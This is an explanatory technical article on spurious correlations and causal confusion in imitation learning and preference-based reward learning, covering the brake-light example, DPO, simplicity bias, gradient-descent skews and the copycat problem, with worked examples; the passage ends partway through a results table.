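# Spurious correlations and invariance in imitation learning and reward learning

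## What are imitation learning, reward learning and spurious correlations?

Imitation learning trains a machine to act by making it predict what a human expert did. Reward learning trains a model to score behaviour, usually from human judgements about which of two results is better, and a second stage of training then uses the scores. Engineers use these methods when they cannot write the goal as a formula. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Both methods learn statistical patterns from human data, and some of those patterns are spurious correlations, in which a feature of the input accompanies the right answer without being the reason for it.

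*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. An engineer trains two neural networks of identical design on recordings of a human driver. Network A receives a camera image of the windscreen and dashboard, and network B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both reproduce the recorded driving with little error, but only B drives well on the road. The dashboard has an indicator light that comes on as soon as the driver presses the brake, and A has learned to brake when the light is on, regardless of whether there is a pedestrian in the road. De Haan and colleagues treat worse driving despite more information as the telltale symptom of this failure, which they call causal misidentification. Most later authors call it causal confusion.

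### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration is a recording of an expert at work: a sequence of observations, each with the action the expert took. A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, these days usually a neural network that outputs a probability for every possible action. Behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, goes back to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964. It treats the demonstrations as a pile of solved exercises and trains the policy to give the expert's answer. In the notation of *Physical AI*, training minimises the loss

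$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(h,g,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $h$ the history of observations up to that moment, $g$ the task, $a$ the expert's action and $\theta$ the adjustable weights of the policy $\pi_\theta$. A policy that gave the expert's action a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss; one that gave it 0.1 adds about 2.3. Policies that output a single number, such as a steering angle, use the squared or absolute error instead, and the choice makes no difference to the problem at hand.

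In driving, unlike in labelling photographs, each action changes what the machine observes next. Similarly, a slightly misaligned grasp gives a robot a view of the cup that no demonstration contains, so the policy has no example to follow. Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. It often comes from changes in the world, such as a new city or new users. In imitation learning, the policy's own actions cause some of the shift, so low error on the demonstrations does not guarantee success at the task.

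### Learning from preferences

Human judgements of relative quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The training data consist of preference pairs. For a language model, each pair includes a prompt $x$, the response a rater preferred, $y_w$, and the one they rejected, $y_l$. In robotics, the rater compares two trajectories, or stretches of behaviour.

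A reward model $r(x,y)$ assigns a number to a response, while the data contain only choices. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, connects the two:

$$\Pr(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two responses to the same prompt $x$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, each is preferred half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 is preferred 95% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the difference in rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, and no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level of the reward. The same formula applies to trajectories, where a trajectory's reward is the sum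 of the rewards of its steps.

Training picks the reward model under which the observed choices are most probable. That means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

which is the loss of behavioural cloning again, with the rater's choice in place of the expert's action. The label is thin evidence, though. It shows which response won and nothing about why. As *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out, the model has to make up for this with statistics over many similar pairs, so if a large share of the winning responses are detailed or polite, detail and politeness can gain weight everywhere, including for prompts where they are beside the point.

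There are two main ways to get from preferences to a policy. The older one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model first and then trains the policy by trial and error to earn a high reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model before this stage, and $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. It also preserves some variety in the answers.

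Direct preference optimisation (DPO), their own proposal, skips the separate reward model. They start from a known result: the policy that solves the problem above is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

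Computing $Z(x)$ would take a sum over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between responses to one prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model at all:

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

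The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the implicit reward, which is high for a response that the trained policy makes much more likely than the reference policy does. DPO therefore still fits a reward to the preference pairs, but the policy itself represents that reward. A misleading pattern in the pairs can distort the implicit reward as easily as it can distort a separate reward model.

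### Causal and spurious features

A feature is any property of the input that a model can respond to. A causal feature, such as a pedestrian in the road or the correctness of an answer, determines the expert's action or the rater's preference. A spurious feature, such as the brake light, predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it, so the link can break when the model is in use. For preference data, *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) lists length, politeness, formatting and agreement with the user as spurious features. It splits the description of each response into a causal part and a spurious part, and distinguishes them by assuming that human preferences stay the same when the spurious features change and the causal ones are held fixed. De Haan and colleagues call a spurious feature a "nuisance variable",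 and *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) calls a causal feature a "core feature".

The definition fits the brake light exactly but response length less well. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* includes the example of annotators who favour longer or more formal answers when the quality of content is fixed. For those annotators, length does determine the label, which contradicts the assumption. The paper still counts such features as spurious because, by design, they should not influence the policy, even if they influence annotators. That use of the word is reasonable, but it requires a judgement about what the label was supposed to measure, which the brake light example does not.

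Neither the cloning loss nor the preference loss distinguishes causal features from spurious ones. Minimising either one is a case of empirical risk minimisation, the rule behind most of machine learning, which selects the available model with the lowest average loss on the training examples. Any feature that lowers this average is worth using under that rule. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) calls reliance on spurious associations "a feature, not a bug", since ignoring a predictive signal would be wasteful unless something in the training prevents its use.

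### Observing and intervening

To say precisely what is wrong with the brake light, researchers use causal graphs. A causal graph shows each variable as a point and draws an arrow from each cause to its effect. The camera sees the light as it is now, and the light reflects what the driver's foot was doing a moment ago, so the graph needs two time steps:

```
hazard earlier → braking earlier → brake light now
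hazard earlier → hazard now → braking now
```

The light and the present braking are correlated because both result from the same hazard, although the light does not cause the braking. A variable that influences two others is called a confounder, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the road hazard as one in its version of the example. Kaddour and colleagues give a medical example, in which a doctor gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to healthy patients. Even if both treatments work equally well, the expensive treatment will correlate with bad outcomes in the records.

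An intervention, written $do(\cdot)$, sets a variable to a chosen value. In the graph, it deletes every arrow that points into that variable. For example, $p(\text{action} \mid \text{light})$ is how often the driver brakes when the light is observed to be on, while $p(\text{action} \mid do(\text{light}))$ is how often the driver would brake if a mechanic rewired the light to stay on.

The answers can be far apart, as in this invented example. Of 1,000 recorded moments of driving, the light is on in 100, and the driver is braking in 90 of those. The light is off in the other 900, and the driver is braking in 10 of those.

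| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Observed: $p(\text{brake} \mid \text{light})$ | 90% | 1.1% |
| Intervened: $p(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light}))$ | 10% | 10% |

The bottom row is the driver's overall rate of braking, 100 moments in 1,000. Rewiring the bulb doesn't change the number of pedestrians in the road, so the rate stays the same.

Behavioural cloning estimates the top row, but a policy that has to cope with changed circumstances needs the bottom row. De Haan and colleagues point out that any shift in the observations can be modelled as an intervention on them, so a policy that correctly models $p(\text{action} \mid do(\text{observation}))$ is robust to such shifts. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner can match the expert under every intervention on the observations only if it has the right causal graph.

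*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) draws a causal graph for preference data, in which the prompt and each response lead to a reward that exists only in the rater's head, and the two rewards lead to the label. The matching intervention is to lengthen an answer without changing its substance and ask the rater again. Ordinary datasets contain no such trials, only the pairs someone happened to collect, so the paper sets out three conditions for reading an observed association as a causal effect. First, the recorded label must be the one the rater would give to exactly that pair. Second, no hidden factor may influence both which texts a rater sees and how the rater judges them. This condition fails if medical experts write the specialised prompts and also happen to like jargon. Third, every relevant combination of features must have some chance of appearing,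 which is called overlap. Complete answers are rarely short, so a dataset may contain very few examples that help separate the effect of completeness from that of length.

### Why held-out accuracy cannot expose a spurious feature

Engineers usually check a model with a held-out test: they set aside a random part of the data before training and measure the model's error on it afterwards. This catches a model that has memorised its training examples, but it does not catch network A.

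Suppose A has learned a crude rule: brake only if the light is on. In the invented recordings, this rule is wrong at 20 of 1,000 moments, the 10 when the driver starts to brake and the 10 when the driver lets go. A random fifth of the data contains about 4 of those errors among its 200 moments, so held-out accuracy is about 98%, the same as in training. It would still be about 98% with a million moments, because a random split leaves the same correlations in both parts. On the road, however, A's braking controls the light, not the driver's. The car sets off with the brake released and the light off, so A does not brake, which keeps the light off, and this closed loop means that A never brakes.

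A policy that observed the road perfectly would have scored 100%, so the test does provide slight evidence for the right rule. But this advantage is easily lost, because recognising a pedestrian in a camera image is harder than reading a lamp. A policy that watches the road but is wrong 3% of the time scores 97%, which is below the lamp reader's score, so an engineer who chooses by held-out accuracy picks the lamp reader.

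Kaddour and colleagues trace the weakness to the assumption that justifies random splits, which is that all data, including future inputs, are drawn independently from one distribution. In their example, an image classifier recognises cows on alpine pastures but misses a cow on a beach. If the held-out photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs, they also show cows on grass, so testing on them would not reveal this failure.

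Low held-out error can be misleading for reward models too. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) uses the term "reward misidentification" for a learned reward that has low error on held-out preferences but produces poor behaviour once a policy optimises it. The optimisation itself causes the distribution shift, because the policy searches for high-scoring behaviours and can end up with ones that no rater ever compared.

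A test can expose a spurious feature by breaking the correlation, for instance by masking the dashboard or padding a correct answer with empty sentences. To design such a test, the engineer must already suspect the dashboard lamp or the padding. Invariance methods try to relax that requirement by comparing data sources in which the spurious correlations differ.

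## Why does ordinary training make a model rely on a spurious feature?

Using any feature that predicts the label lowers the average loss, which explains why network A makes some use of the brake light. It does not explain why the light gets so much weight when the pedestrian is also in the picture. A spurious feature can gain this much weight in three ways. First, it may carry information about the label that the observed causes lack. Second, it may be redundant but still gain weight because of noise, a shortage of data or the training procedure. Third, the data may contain no example in which the spurious feature and the cause disagree, so fitting the data cannot settle which one to use.

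### When the spurious feature adds information

Suppose a driver brakes because of a hazard $X_1$ that the camera sees, and also because of things the camera misses, such as a horn. A gauge $X_2$ shows how hard the driver is braking, with a small error. A linear model in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) fits this story:

$$X_1 = \varepsilon_0, \qquad Y = X_1 + \varepsilon_1, \qquad X_2 = Y + \varepsilon_2$$

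Here $Y$ is the braking, the random terms $\varepsilon_0$ and $\varepsilon_1$ both have variance $v$, and the gauge error $\varepsilon_2$ has variance 1. The hazard and the gauge each give an estimate of $Y$, one with error variance $v$ and the other with error variance 1. Least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest average squared error, weights the two estimates in inverse proportion to those variances:

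$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{v+1}\,X_1 + \frac{v}{v+1}\,X_2$$

The remaining error is $v/(v+1)$.

| $v$ | Weight on hazard | Weight on gauge | Error, hazard only | Error, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 10 | 0.91 |

At $v = 10$, the gauge gets ten times the weight of the hazard, although the gauge has no influence on the driver. More recordings would not correct these weights, because they already minimize the expected squared error. *Invariant Risk Minimization* points out that pooling recordings from several sources does not help either if $v$ is large in those sources.

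The same thing happens in classification. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study a model in which the label generates two groups of features. One group has the same relation to the label in every data source, while the other group's relation to the label varies between sources. They assume infinitely many examples from each source, so a shortage of data can't affect the result. The Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error on the training distribution, still uses the varying features because they are informative about the label.

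Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid calling such features "spurious" because, they argue, a feature caused by the label has a real correlation with it. This is true of the gauge, which responds to the braking. But for a policy that has to do the braking itself, the gauge is as unreliable as the brake light.

If better sensors recorded everything the driver responds to, a model could predict the braking exactly from those causes and give the gauge a weight of zero. However, training does not guarantee that the model will ignore inputs that don't cause the braking.

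### When the causes already suffice

Suppose a reward model scores answers from two features, quality and length. Both have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the label equals quality exactly. With enough data, least squares gives quality a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0. Length alone predicts the label well, but it adds no information about it once quality is known.

Now let the model receive only a noisy reading of quality, with a noise variance of 0.5. The best weights solve

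$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} w_{\text{quality}} \\ w_{\text{length}} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

where the matrix holds the variances and covariance of the two inputs, and the right-hand side holds their covariances with the label. The solution is 0.42 for quality and 0.47 for length. Length now gets the larger weight, and including it cuts the squared error from 0.33 to 0.21. The noise has put the reward model in the position of the driver with the gauge: length helps to correct errors in the quality reading, so more data of the same kind does not remove its weight. The noise need not come from a sensor. A network that recognises good reasoning only roughly is, in effect, working from a noisy reading of quality.

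Even with a clean reading of quality, a model trained on a small dataset can put weight on length by accident. Suppose raters make errors with variance 1. With 100 examples, the fitted weight on length is typically about 0.17 above or below zero. With 10,000 examples, it is about 0.017 above or below. The error is larger when quality and length nearly always move together, because only the few examples where they diverge can separate their effects.

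Regularisation has a more systematic effect. Ridge regression, a common form of it, adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, in order to stop a model from fitting noise. In the noise-free example, the weight on length becomes

$$w_{\text{length}} = \frac{0.8\,\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2 - 0.64}$$

The weight on length is 0 at $\lambda = 0$, rises to 0.25 at $\lambda = 0.6$ and falls back towards 0 as the penalty shrinks every weight. At the peak, quality has a weight of only 0.5. Because the penalty applies to squared weights, it is larger for one large weight than for two moderate ones, so the model can reduce it by using length in place of part of quality.

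Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove a general version of this in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. They measure reliance on a spurious feature by swapping the causal feature for an unrelated one. For example, they replace the boat in a photograph of a boat on blue water with a truck, then measure how far the model's output still follows the label "boat". The expected reliance is zero without regularisation but generally positive with ridge regression, and it shrinks again only when $\lambda$ is very large. The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, labels that depend linearly on the causal feature, and a number of examples proportional to the number of input dimensions.

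They also prove that, given enough data and uncorrelated causal inputs of equal variance, the $\lambda$ with the lowest test error lies in the range where raising $\lambda$ increases reliance on the spurious feature. Most engineers tune $\lambda$ on held-out data, where the boats are on blue water too, so they end up with a model that relies on the spurious feature to some extent.

Larger models can still rely on the spurious feature when the penalty is turned off. Bombari and Mondelli analyse a network with a very wide, fixed layer of random units and a trained output layer. Even with $\lambda = 0$, its predictions match those of ridge regression with a positive penalty, whose size depends on the shape of the units' response. In their simulation with 2,000 examples, a standard S-shaped response acts like a penalty of about 0.05 and produces clear reliance on the spurious feature, while a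 nearly linear response acts like a penalty of about 0.005 and produces almost none. A network with a fixed random layer only crudely approximates a fully trained one, but they also trained two-layer networks on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks, and these showed substantial spurious correlations with little or no penalty.

### When the data never separate the features

If the correlation between quality and length rises from 0.8 to 1, every good answer is long and every bad one is short. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 then fits the data perfectly, whether the weight is all on quality, all on length, or split between them. The predictions of these models differ only on short good answers and long bad ones, which the dataset does not contain. This is a failure of overlap, and more data from the same source cannot fix it. Bombari and Mondelli's theorem excludes this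 case because it requires some variation in the spurious feature that the causal feature does not explain.

Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, describe an equivalent problem in robotics. Recording demonstrations is expensive, so engineers often record many in the same few rooms. If a certain background texture appears with a certain object in every recording, a policy can use either one to choose its grasp. Which one it uses becomes apparent only when the object appears against a new background.

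When several sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, something as arbitrary as the scale of the features can affect which one training reaches. Gradient descent trains a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For a linear model with all weights starting at zero, it reaches the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. If quality and length are on the same scale, each gets a weight of 0.5. If length is measured in units that make its values three times as large, the weights become 0.1 on quality and 0.3 on length, so length accounts for 90% of every prediction even though the answers and raters are the same. Tong and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Hermann and others, call a feature "available" if a model can extract it easily, and they note that deep networks can favour an available feature over a more predictive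 one.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple features first, or to learn only those. It is the usual explanation of why a network uses the background of a photograph instead of the object. Researchers don't agree on how to measure simplicity. Some use the size of the smallest network that can compute a feature, and others use the number of straight segments needed to separate the classes.

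According to Bombari and Mondelli, a feature is easy to learn when most of its variance lies along a few directions. A blue background is an example, because it changes in few ways from one photograph to the next. They processed the backgrounds in 10,000 photographs of boats and trucks to spread this variance more evenly. The more evenly it was spread, the less a regression model relied on the background. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a related result for networks. After each round of training, the strongest directions in the network's weights were blocked and the network was trained again. In a test with extreme simplicity bias, this was enough to make the network learn further features. According to the same work, no generic solution to simplicity bias is known.

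Simplicity does not fully explain why models rely on spurious features. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020), Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur asked why models use these features even when the causal feature is easy to learn. They studied only tasks in which the causal feature predicts the label perfectly, a straight boundary can separate the classes, and the spurious feature takes only two values and is sometimes wrong. Trained models still used the spurious feature. The paper attributes this to two properties of the data, called geometric skew and statistical skew.

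### Geometric skew

Geometric skew concerns the max-margin classifier, the linear classifier with the smallest weights that still give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Nagarajan and colleagues observed on two standard image datasets that these weights have to grow as the training set grows. They suspect, but do not prove, that this happens because larger datasets contain more of the rare, difficult examples.

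Suppose most cows in a dataset stand on grass and most camels on sand, with a few exceptions. A model could classify every photograph by the animal's shape, but this takes large weights because there are many photographs to fit. It could instead use the background for the ordinary photographs and shape mainly for the exceptions. This solution needs smaller weights overall, because there are few exceptions to fit using shape.

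Let $r$ be the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for the whole dataset. Leaving out small correction terms, the weight on the background, $w_{\text{sp}}$, satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

when the background feature takes the values $+1$ and $-1$. If exceptions are rare and $r = 0.04$, the background has a weight of at least 0.6. If exceptions are common and $r = 0.9$, its weight is at most 0.11. A weight near 1 is dangerous, because moving a cow from grass to sand then changes its score by 2, enough to push a typical score of 1 onto the wrong side.

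### Statistical skew

Duplicating photographs leaves the max-margin classifier unchanged, because a copy adds no new constraint, but it does affect gradient descent, which responds to how often each kind of example appears. Nagarajan and colleagues demonstrate this on a dataset with four kinds of point. The causal feature equals the label, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and the spurious feature equals the label in a share $p$ of the examples and its opposite in the rest. The max-margin classifier for this dataset ignores the spurious feature.

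Gradient descent gets there extremely slowly. At the start, all examples have the same loss and pull on the weights equally hard, so the spurious feature receives a net push of $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. With an exponential loss, weights that start at zero and infinitely small steps, the weights after training time $t$ are

$$w_{\text{sp}} = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+2pt}{1+2(1-p)t}, \qquad w_{\text{causal}} = \frac{1}{2}\ln\big[(1+2pt)(1+2(1-p)t)\big]$$

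For $p = 0.9$, the spurious weight levels off at about 1.1, while the causal weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically with time. The ratio of the spurious weight to the causal one is 0.26 at $t = 100$, 0.13 at $t = 10{,}000$ and 0.08 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. The model classifies all four kinds of point correctly throughout. It fails when the spurious feature becomes strong enough to override the causal one, which at $t = 100$ takes a value about four times its size in training.

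Nagarajan and colleagues proved a general version of this slow decline for linear models and tested the effect in neural networks. They made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They then duplicated the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced one, although both sets contained the same distinct images. The theory also shows that, without either skew, linear models on these easy tasks give the spurious feature little or no weight. Nagarajan and colleagues expect further causes of failure in harder tasks and deeper networks.

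### A shortcut that crowds out the real signal

Theory from 2026 takes up some of those harder tasks. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for the part of a network that handles the spurious feature to learn faster than the part that handles the causal one:

$$\beta^{s}(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^{c}$$

Here $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and causal features in the input, and $\alpha$ is how often the spurious feature agrees with the label. The factor $2\alpha - 1$ is the same net push as in the four-point dataset. If the spurious feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, the network learns it faster than the causal feature once it is 1.11 times as strong. At 75% agreement, it has to be twice as strong. The result covers only the early stages of training, and a network could in principle learn the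 causal feature better later.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) follow the process further, in a task where the causal rule is more complex than the shortcut. Each input is a long list of $+1$s and $-1$s. The label is $+1$ if the first two values differ and $-1$ if they match, so neither value alone predicts the label. The third value is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples (this $\lambda$ is not the ridge penalty). They train both layers of a two-layer network by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a fresh random batch of examples.

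The weights on the shortcut grow exponentially from the start. The weights on the real signal grow at a similar rate, but from a much smaller initial update. Under the logistic loss, an example that the network already classifies with confidence contributes almost nothing to the next step. Once the shortcut has made the network confident about the ordinary examples, their contribution nearly vanishes, and the exceptions are too few to make up for it. The growth of the weights on the real signal then slows exponentially. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that after an amount of training that would have been enough to learn the real rule if the shortcut were absent, accuracy approaches 100% on the ordinary examples and 0% on the exceptions.

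The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer, so it applies to data in which the two features almost always agree. The network can do better when the share is fixed. In simulations with inputs of length 100 and a large enough share of exceptions, the shortcut weights rose and then fell, and several of the network's ten hidden units learned the real rule after about 500 steps. Other units kept the shortcut.

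A simplified model of a single unit, also from LaBonte and Muthukumar, shows how much the exceptions matter. Once the shortcut has settled, the real signal grows at the rate

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This is about 0.40 when 10% of the examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so the same growth takes more than four times as long at 1%. They leave to future work a full proof for whole networks with a fixed share of exceptions.

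### How the amount of data changes the choice

Since exceptions are what teach a model the real rule, a larger dataset ought to help. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that it does up to a point, and can then do harm. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The description has two parts: the bits needed to specify a model, and the bits needed to correct its errors on $N$ examples. Up to a constant that is the same for every model, the total is

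$$\text{cost} = L(\text{model}) + N \times (\text{excess bits per label})$$

Suppose a model that uses a simple shortcut takes 100 bits to specify and wastes 0.4 bits per label. A causal model takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.1 per label. A third model, which also uses intricate clues about where each example came from, takes 10,000 bits and wastes none. The shortcut model uses the fewest total bits up to 3,000 examples, the causal model from there to 90,000, and the third model beyond that. The third model can fail in a new place where those clues mean something else. At the first switch, more data cures reliance on a redundant shortcut. The second switch happens because the clues carry information that the causes lack, as the gauge did.

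Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits, training networks to tell small digits from large ones. The digit's colour was a simple shortcut, and a watermark drawn from a large set of patterns was a complex but highly predictive clue. They used training datasets of many sizes and measured reliance on each feature by shuffling it across the test images and recording the drop in accuracy. The networks switched from colour to shape and, in the watermark experiments, from shape to watermark. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

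The agreement is impressive, but the theory predicts only how the features compete. It takes their relative difficulty as given, because the number of bits for a model comes from how quickly a network learns each feature in isolation. It also assumes that a model uses one kind of feature at a time, whereas the real networks moved gradually from one to the next.

Unlike these networks, modern robot and language models rarely start from random weights. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data makes complex features easier to learn, because the model has already learned much of what it needs to represent them. A pretrained model could then switch from a shortcut to the causal feature after fewer examples. For the same reason, it could also learn complex but unreliable features sooner.

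## How does an imitator come to copy the wrong cue?

The brake light is one of many traces that a driver's earlier actions leave in the camera image. The car's speed, the gap to the car in front and the blur at the edge of the picture also depend on earlier braking. Drivers rarely change what they are doing from one split second to the next, so any of these traces predicts the next action well.

In de Haan and colleagues' general causal graph for imitation, the confounder $Z^t$ is the previous observation and action together. It influences every part of the present observation, but only some of those parts influence the expert's present action.

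Statistics on the recordings may not reveal which inputs cause the expert's actions. De Haan and colleagues tested this in MountainCar, a simulation in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley. The expert there responds to the car's position and velocity. They added the previous action as a third input and measured how many bits of information each input carries about the expert's next action. The previous action carried 0.65 bits, which is more than one of the two real causes (0.38) and slightly less than the other (0.71).

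A standard test for causes holds the previous state and action, $Z^t$, fixed and checks which inputs still carry information about the expert's action. In MountainCar, each of the three inputs then carried less than 0.03 bits. The car's position and velocity follow from $Z^t$ by the laws of motion, so they add no information once $Z^t$ is known, and the test wrongly rules out both as causes. De Haan and colleagues' remedy therefore relies on interventions, either trying out candidate policies or querying the expert.

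### The experiments of 2019

De Haan and colleagues ran their main experiments on five simulated tasks: MountainCar, Hopper (a one-legged robot that has to hop forward) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning. For each task, the researchers trained two imitators with the same network design on the same demonstrations. One also received the expert's previous action, as an extra number in MountainCar and Hopper and as a small white digit on the screen in the Atari games. The other received random noise in place of the extra number, or the game screen without the digit.

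Both kinds of imitator reached close to zero error on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the imitators that weren't given the previous action approached the expert's reward. Those given it either needed many more demonstrations to match them or never did. In Pong, the imitator given the digit had a lower held-out loss than the one without it, but earned less reward in play.

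A real robot's camera image would not have the last action printed on it. De Haan and colleagues used the digit as a stand-in for less obvious traces of the past, such as those in a memory or a series of earlier frames. As a more realistic case, they cited an experiment from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019), in which two networks of the same design learned to drive in the video game GTA V. Both networks received an overhead view of the road, and one also received the car's own recent path.

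| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions (lower is better) | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions (lower is better) | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network with history predicted the expert better than the one without, but it travelled about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. The spread in collisions is larger than the difference between the two networks, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

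The causal explanation comes from de Haan and colleagues. Wang and colleagues reported only that the addition hurt performance in behavioural cloning, as did maps and a mechanism for attending to particular objects. A map contains no trace of the driver's last action, so extra inputs can evidently do harm in other ways too. The table alone therefore cannot prove that the network was copying.

### The copycat problem

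Researchers had reported for more than 15 years that imitators sometimes do worse with a history of observations than with the latest one alone. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) proposed that many of these cases share a spurious feature, the expert's previous action, and named this the copycat problem. They argued that it arises when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the imitator can recover the previous action from its observations. Two successive frames are often enough to recover that action, even when it isn't given as an input.

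In their example, a car waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. Suppose the recording has ten frames a second, with 30 seconds of waiting and 30 of driving. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong on one frame out of 600, an error rate of 0.17%. On the road, the same policy never moves, because its previous action is always to brake. Other researchers had already seen cars stay stopped in this way and called it the inertia problem.

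Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, turned the example into a rough condition. Let $\epsilon_{CP}$ be the share of frames at which earlier actions do not predict the expert's action, and count an error of 1 for each. Let $\theta^{R*}$ be the weights of the policy that would earn the highest reward. Training prefers copying if

$$\mathrm{MSE}(\theta^{R*}) > \epsilon_{CP}$$

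where the left-hand side is that policy's average squared error on the demonstrations. Even a good policy has some error, since the expert's behaviour is noisy and traffic lights are hard to recognise in a camera image. If that error averages 0.5%, copying wins in the example. A faster camera makes matters worse: at 20 frames a second, the recording has 1,200 frames and still only one change of action, so the error from copying halves.

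Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is only a guide. Some other policy might have a lower error than the copycat and also drive well.

In 2020, Wen and colleagues tested whether trained imitators copy past actions by measuring how predictable their actions were. The imitators controlled six simulated robots and received only the joint positions from the current and previous time steps, so they had to work out speed from the difference. Wen and colleagues then let the expert and the imitator act, and trained a separate small network to predict each one's next action from its previous nine actions, without any observations. A low error therefore means that the past actions nearly determine the next one, whatever is happening around the robot.

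In all six tasks, the imitator was more predictable than the expert it had learned from. Four of them allow a direct comparison with reward:

| Task | Prediction error, expert | Prediction error, imitator | Ratio | Imitator's reward as a share of the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.098 | 0.030 | 3.3 | 61% |
| Walker2d | 0.025 | 0.0046 | 5.4 | 24% |
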